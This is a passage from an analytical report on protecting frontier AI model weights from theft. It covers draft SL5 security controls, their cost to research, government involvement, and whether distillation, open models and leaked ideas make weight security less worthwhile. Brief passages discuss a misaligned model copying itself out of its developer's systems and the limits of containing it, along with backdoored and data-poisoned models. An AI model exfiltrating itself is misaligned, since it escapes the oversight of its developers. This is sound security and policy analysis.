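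|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; the weights sit in inner "enclaves" with a physical cap on outgoing data | May rule out training one model across several sites |
| Buildings | Windowless, shielded rooms with alarms and double-door entrances, based on US rules for secret intelligence | Builders have to include most of this from the start |
| Chips | Accelerators that keep their memory closed to the host computer and resist physical tampering | Current products fall short, and chip makers need years to change them |
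| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, and two people present in the most sensitive areas | Private vetting may not be good enough against a state |
| Suppliers and data | Inspected components, and a holding area where staff and software screen all incoming data | Nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned |

The cap on outgoing data is the clearest example of a defence that works even after an intruder gets in. If the physical link from an enclave carried only 100 kilobits per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights through it would take about five years, even for an attacker who controlled every computer inside. A thief who first compressed the weights 16-fold would still need almost four months, which would give the security team much longer to notice than they would have without the cap. The draft also requires two encryption devices from different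 suppliers on connections between sites, so that a flaw or backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The cap would also slow the developer's own work. Two data centres that train one model together have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Under the draft, staff would have to carry anything above the limit on encrypted drives. The draft gives a speculative example of training in which the sites exchange updates on these drives once a day, and concedes that training across sites might prove infeasible. The drives also give thieves a new target, although a stolen drive is useless without the key.

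Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps in confidential computing on chips. First, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on protection in the host's main processor instead of controlling access to their own memory, and commercial products don't claim to resist physical attack. Second, each permitted operation may look harmless while a sequence of them lets data out. They suggest either new hardware that checks the whole sequence or a small set of programs that engineers have verified in combination.

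The draft omits most of the controls that existing government standards require for secret data, though later versions are meant to add them. It has no controls designed specifically to stop a misaligned model from copying itself out, although many of the same barriers would help. It also does not explain how a company could serve its models to the public. The isolated network supports development, training and internal use, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether companies could run finished models at SL5 at all.

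A company could still use the standard for models it doesn't sell. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own research. At that point, they argue, the company would earn more by using a model for internal research than by having it answer customers.

That point may come before the defences are ready. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or greatly accelerate it, as soon as early 2027. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements by July 2027, and the task force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. If Anthropic's early date is right, the first models that justify SL5 will run with weaker protection unless the company delays them.

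Six months is also a long time to take to activate SL5. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning that the model might have critical cyber abilities. A developer that waited for a similar warning before starting to activate SL5 would leave the finished model exposed for months.

### Could any defence stop a top state?

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

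Optimists can argue that SL3, done thoroughly, closes the routes that attackers actually use, since even state hackers often rely on weak passwords. But several of the state methods on RAND's list, such as tampering with a supplier's product, don't depend on such lapses. Anthropic, the company that has written most openly about its controls, excludes advanced state attacks from what it claims to stop.

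The pessimists can point to the resources behind a top-priority operation. A state that has spent decades building access might already have a recruit inside the company or a backdoor in the hardware when the defender starts work. Their conclusion is most convincing if "hinder" means making the attack likely to fail, and less so if delay counts, because a slow physical link delays even an attacker who already controls the servers.

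Even a leading state can mount very few top-priority operations, and its standard operations are far more common. A developer at SL3 is exposed to both kinds. A developer at SL4 should stop most standard operations, so a state would usually have to commit one of its rare and expensive top-priority operations. SL4 would therefore be worth having even if the pessimists are right that SL5 will never work.

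Nobody can settle the disagreement by testing a developer against a real top-priority operation, so the best substitute would be an attack by a government team that uses secret methods. If the team made a serious attempt and failed, the optimists would have much better evidence than they have now. A successful attack would at least show the developer which layer of its defenses had failed.

On theft by the models themselves, Thiergart doesn't believe any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment could buy time to find better solutions. thezvi is likewise unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems, and considers the company's arguments on this point too weak. The realistic aim may be to delay theft, whether by an AI or by a state.

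### The price in research speed

The draft standard would change daily work much more than SL3 does. At SL3, a researcher debugging a model can run her own code on a server beside the weights, within an output quota. In an SL5 enclave she couldn't write and try code interactively, because someone would have to test and digitally sign every program before it ran. If her problem took 20 revisions and each check took an hour, the checks would add two and a half working days.

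She might also have to work in a different place, because the draft puts every terminal connected to the SL5 network inside a shielded room. At least two authorised people must be there at all times. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter unescorted so, read literally, the draft requires a constant escort for any other researcher. Thiergart and colleagues allow more freedom outside the enclaves, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without the same human review.

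Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict separation of information in most US government secrecy programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site next to a data centre. The draft partly addresses this by allowing secure offices in cities, connected to data centres by encrypted links, but it does not establish whether anyone can protect long-distance links from a state.

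In May 2026, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running its own workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It has not published the results. It also plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, which suggests that at least part of the work can continue there.

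The prototype did not focus on physical security, because Anthropic prioritised other work. It therefore tests how inconvenient an isolated network is to use more than how well it would resist a state, which might bribe a guard or tamper with a delivery. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to its July 2027 goals.

The task force's approach is less disruptive because it separates preparation from use. A developer could pay now for suitable buildings and chips but work normally until a model justified the restrictions. This makes sense for items that are expensive to add later and hardly affect daily work. It works less well for habits, because researchers who have never used the restricted tools would have to learn them during an emergency. Regular trials on real projects, like Anthropic's, would help.

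### Intelligence, standards and audits

Governments know things about foreign attackers that companies can't find out themselves. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies access to its classified threat assessments and expertise. If a developer were warned that a state had compromised a particular supplier, or was trying to recruit people in a certain job, it could focus its checks on that supplier or those people. But an agency may hesitate to share a warning that could expose its sources, and the company would need staff cleared to receive it.

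Government agencies might also help with vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels of vetting the strongest practical private version of government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough. A company can interview a candidate's referees, but it can't search secret intelligence records for contacts with a foreign service. Ordinary clearances wouldn't solve the problem either. Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry, and a high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. A faster check designed for AI companies might help, if agencies were willing to assess people they would not normally clear.

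Closer ties with government also carry risks. RAND's warning about intelligence services that can search a company or compel its staff applies to friendly governments too. A developer that gives officials permanent access to its systems creates more insiders and may find it harder to refuse later demands for the model. Sharing threat information requires much less access than having officials help run the defences, so it is a safer place to begin.

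Better information won't help much if companies lack a reason to act on it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The case for a requirement is strongest where security slows research, because a company that accepts the delay alone loses ground to its competitors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for example, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach RAND's SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

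Existing laws in the EU and California require developers to address weight security but set no numerical security level. A stricter rule would need to define which companies it covers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would exempt small companies, which could hardly afford SL4. They could also miss a small company that had trained a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

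Thiergart also suggests rewarding developers that reach a certain security level. A government could offer them cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, which would be valuable to companies that are short of power and in a hurry to build data centres. Someone would have to confirm that a company had reached the level, because otherwise it could qualify on paperwork alone.

The draft standard borrows the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms but replaces the government's accrediting official with the company's own chief security officer or site manager, so companies would certify themselves. That is understandable in a voluntary draft, but it would be a poor basis for a legal requirement. The person certifying the building would work for the company that wanted to use it, and would probably answer to the chief executive, whom the controls are also supposed to restrain.

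Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems so that they can assess safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. Outside evaluators could read the six caveats that Anthropic redacted, try to get past the controls, and publish the company's security level without describing the gaps.

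Evaluators would also become insiders. A state would have an obvious reason to recruit someone who can test the controls on the weights, so evaluators would need vetting, expiring permissions and narrow interfaces, like other insiders. Most would not need access to the weights. For example, an evaluator could check that a physical link carries no more than its permitted rate by sending dummy data through it.

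## Is securing weights worth its cost if rivals can catch up by other routes?

Sceptics doubt that securing weights is worthwhile, because a rival can get much of what a thief would gain without breaking in. Some developers publish models that are almost as capable as a closed model a few months after its release. Others train their models on a closed model's answers, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. If these routes are good enough, a developer that slows its own research to guard its weights delays its rivals only briefly.

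### The lag between closed and open models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On that estimate, a state that steals a closed model risks a covert operation to get capabilities it could soon download in an open one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue.

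A reported lead can also shrink quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 was still well behind on ExploitBench, so its release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyberattacks.

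Epoch's figure also measures only how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level, which is the time a thief would gain. Nobody can measure that time in advance, but it may well exceed four months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Moonshot gained 3.4 points in the 12 weeks between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, so at that pace it would need more than six months to gain 8.

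The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although it warns that poor hosting of the open models may inflate the private figures. For cyber skill, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, near the top of the range AISI had estimated in July. This is good evidence that the average lag understates the lag in dangerous abilities, though it still points to a lag of months rather than years.

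The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while it did safety work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing, criminals would have to wait longer, but a government with access to those developers would not.

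### How much time a theft gives an attacker

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day its developer finishes it, and the developer gives it to defenders the same day. The defenders need six months to find and repair the flaws the model can exploit. A month is exposed if an attacker has the model's abilities and the repairs are unfinished.

| | Open models catch up after 4 months | Open models catch up after 18 months |
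|---|---|---|
| Head start the thief gains | 4 months | 18 months |
| Exposed months without a theft | 2 | 0 |
| Exposed months with a theft | 6 | 6 |
| Exposed months the theft adds | 4 | 6 |

The theft adds as many exposed months as the lag before open models catch up or the time defenders need for repairs, whichever is shorter. Because repairs take six months, the theft adds 4 exposed months if the lag is 4 months, and only 6 if the lag is 18 months. If repairs took two years, as they might for old hospital equipment, the theft would add 4 exposed months at the shorter lag and 18 at the longer one.

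If open models catch up after four months, weight security cannot prevent the two exposed months that follow. If the chance of theft is 25 per cent, perfect security would prevent one exposed month on average, the same as repairing the flaws one month faster, so sceptics can reasonably ask which costs less.

The calculation treats every month of exposure as equally harmful, although a published model is available to any criminal and a state may keep a stolen one to itself. It also leaves out uses that repairs can't stop, such as speeding up the thief's AI research.

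There is direct evidence that short delays matter for repairs. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so the result also shows that attackers can do serious damage without stealing anything.

The thief may also get the model before defenders do. With a four-month lag, a theft three months before defenders began their repairs would add seven months of exposure instead of four. Developers do have unreleased models that could be stolen. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model. Outsiders don't know how far ahead of public models these are, because public measures of the lag mostly leave them out. Epoch's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system,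 but without a score.

### Copying a model from its answers

Distilling a model requires only the access a customer has. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

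Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records with these claims, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

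The replies mostly dispute what such evidence implies. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft and signed by more than 70 organisations in July 2026, defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. It accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but asks governments to address it through targeted legal and commercial measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that US officials had considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation.

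Another reply is that Chinese developers may simply be good at building models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considers this the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results and points out that the company has worked on the GLM series since 2021. Z.ai made the open model with the highest score on Epoch's cyber index, but it wasn't among the three companies Anthropic accused. The accusations therefore don't explain that model's cyber skills, even if they are all true.

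Epoch calls the evidence on how much distillation helps "patchy". In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The amount of data is not much of an obstacle, since researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

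Distilled copies can be weaker than the original, by amounts that vary with the task. A copy of R1 with 7 billion weights scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 49.1 per cent, against 71.5 for R1. A larger copy, with 32 billion weights, scored 62.1 per cent on the science test. This is good evidence that a small copy loses some abilities, but neither test measures skill at cyberattacks. Epoch adds that for a model to reason well in many settings, a developer will probably still have to train it through the model's own trial and error.

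Anthropic largely accepts the sceptics' estimate of the delay. In a company post on 27 July, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic profits from its lead and wants stronger action against distillation, so his estimate isn't independent evidence.

Unlike theft, distillation requires computing power and a capable training team, which rival developers have and most criminal gangs lack. It also works only on models the copier can query. As Epoch points out, leading companies could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. A rival would then have to steal the weights, recruit someone with access, or reach the same level independently. The distillation objection is therefore much stronger for a model on general sale than for one its developer withholds.

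### Ideas that leave with people

A rival can also learn how to build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months' worth of insights it lacked to make up the difference.

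Such knowledge is much harder to contain than a file of weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An output quota doesn't protect ideas that can be explained in a few sentences.

Most of the study's 44 routes carry over from RAND's list for weights, but six are new:

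- former employees;
- drawing information out of someone in conversation;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

The twenty experts who contributed considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Their ratings are based on judgement, as are RAND's scores for weights.

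RAND sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), which match the five classes of attacker in its scale for securing weights. Each level builds on the one below it and on the corresponding level of protection for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions; private copies of AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
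| ISL3 | Formal compartments, which limit each group to part of the knowledge; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two-person access; isolated networks; travel rules; compulsory reporting of relationships | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe |

Sceptics can point out that a developer which pays for strong weight security but stays at ISL2 leaves open a cheaper way to catch up. Ideas also spread without theft. Epoch cites academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

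Whether stolen weights are more useful than a stolen training method depends on the thief. Weights can be used immediately, while a training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A ransomware gang would therefore have little use for a method, but a state with a large AI industry might value it more than the weights, because it can improve several generations of models. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a developer that wants to protect its ideas has to protect its weights as well.

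Epoch doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. The leader can learn from its rivals too, and a rival that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continues to advance. This argument rests on a few cases rather than a measurement, but it suggests that leaked ideas reduce the value of weight security without eliminating it.

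### Secrecy, scrutiny and power

Some objections to securing weights would hold even if theft gave a rival a long lead. Dividing research into compartments slows it because people can't combine what they know. It may also prevent safety researchers from learning about a problem that another team has found. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that the highest security levels were costly and necessary against the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company.

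Most of that burden comes from protecting ideas, and a developer can choose different security levels for its ideas and its weights. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 (ISL2) for its insights. It could then publish research and let employees talk fairly freely while still restricting copies of the model. But at the top level for weights, the isolated rooms and checked programs would slow research even if the company kept none of its ideas secret.

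Closed weights make outside scrutiny harder. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own work on model transparency, requires access to the weights. The open letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many people can examine an open model and improve its safeguards.

Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a fault in it. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the letter, warned in guidance published in October that tests show how a model behaves but can't establish where it came from or what someone has done to it. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open Alibaba model using a public dataset and a rented chip, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They thought almost nothing in ordinary use would detect it.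 Open weights make more kinds of research possible, but an evaluator working inside the developer could do some of that research without the weights being public.

The letter's signatories also fear concentrated power. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and lets a few providers control critical technology. Strong weight security helps those providers keep their position. But theft is a poor remedy, because it usually gives the model to just one other powerful organisation, and only a public leak spreads it widely. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, and stolen weights could help it do so.

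Both sides of the debate over open weights have commercial interests. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business, which Amodei denied. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's signatories include companies that sell chips and hosting to users of open models, as well as OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed. A company can oppose a ban on publishing weights, as the letter does, and still guard the weights it doesn't publish.

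One objection to securing weights is that secrecy can leave defenders without capable models. Hugging Face ran into closed models' filters when it investigated the July break-in. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

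The Hugging Face case shows that a defender may need a model that someone else's filters can't block. It doesn't show that the defender needs the strongest closed weights, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the best closed American models. A developer could have met the same need by giving a verified security team access without the filters. The developer would have to verify the team quickly during an attack, and the team's company would depend on the developer's goodwill.

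Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether wide access favours defence in general. He thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers and gives biology as his example: if a model helped someone make a new virus quickly, defending against it could still take years. That is plausible, but neither it nor one successful investigation settles the question for software, where a vendor can sometimes repair a flaw for millions of users with one update.

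### The facts in dispute

The case for weight security varies with the attacker. A state with its own AI developers can catch up by every other route, so it may gain only a few months from stealing a model that is already on sale. A criminal gang can't train a frontier model, so it has to steal one or wait for an open equivalent. The measures that stop gangs are also much cheaper than those meant to stop states. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against spending on the highest security levels for models that anyone can already use.

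Beyond that, the two sides differ on several facts:

- **How long open models will take to match the biggest recent jumps in cyber skill.** The first open-weight model to take over AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, would provide a date to compare with GPT-6 Astra's.
- **How quickly defenders can repair what a new model finds.** This may take weeks for a browser and years for industrial equipment.
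- **How much cyber skill a distilled copy keeps.** Researchers could test copies and originals on the same exploit tasks, as they already have on mathematics and science.
- **How far unreleased models are ahead, and for how long.** Only the developers know, although outside evaluators could publish an estimate.
- **How likely a theft is, and how much research the stronger defences would cost.** Anthropic's productivity tests in isolated environments would help with the second question if the company published them.
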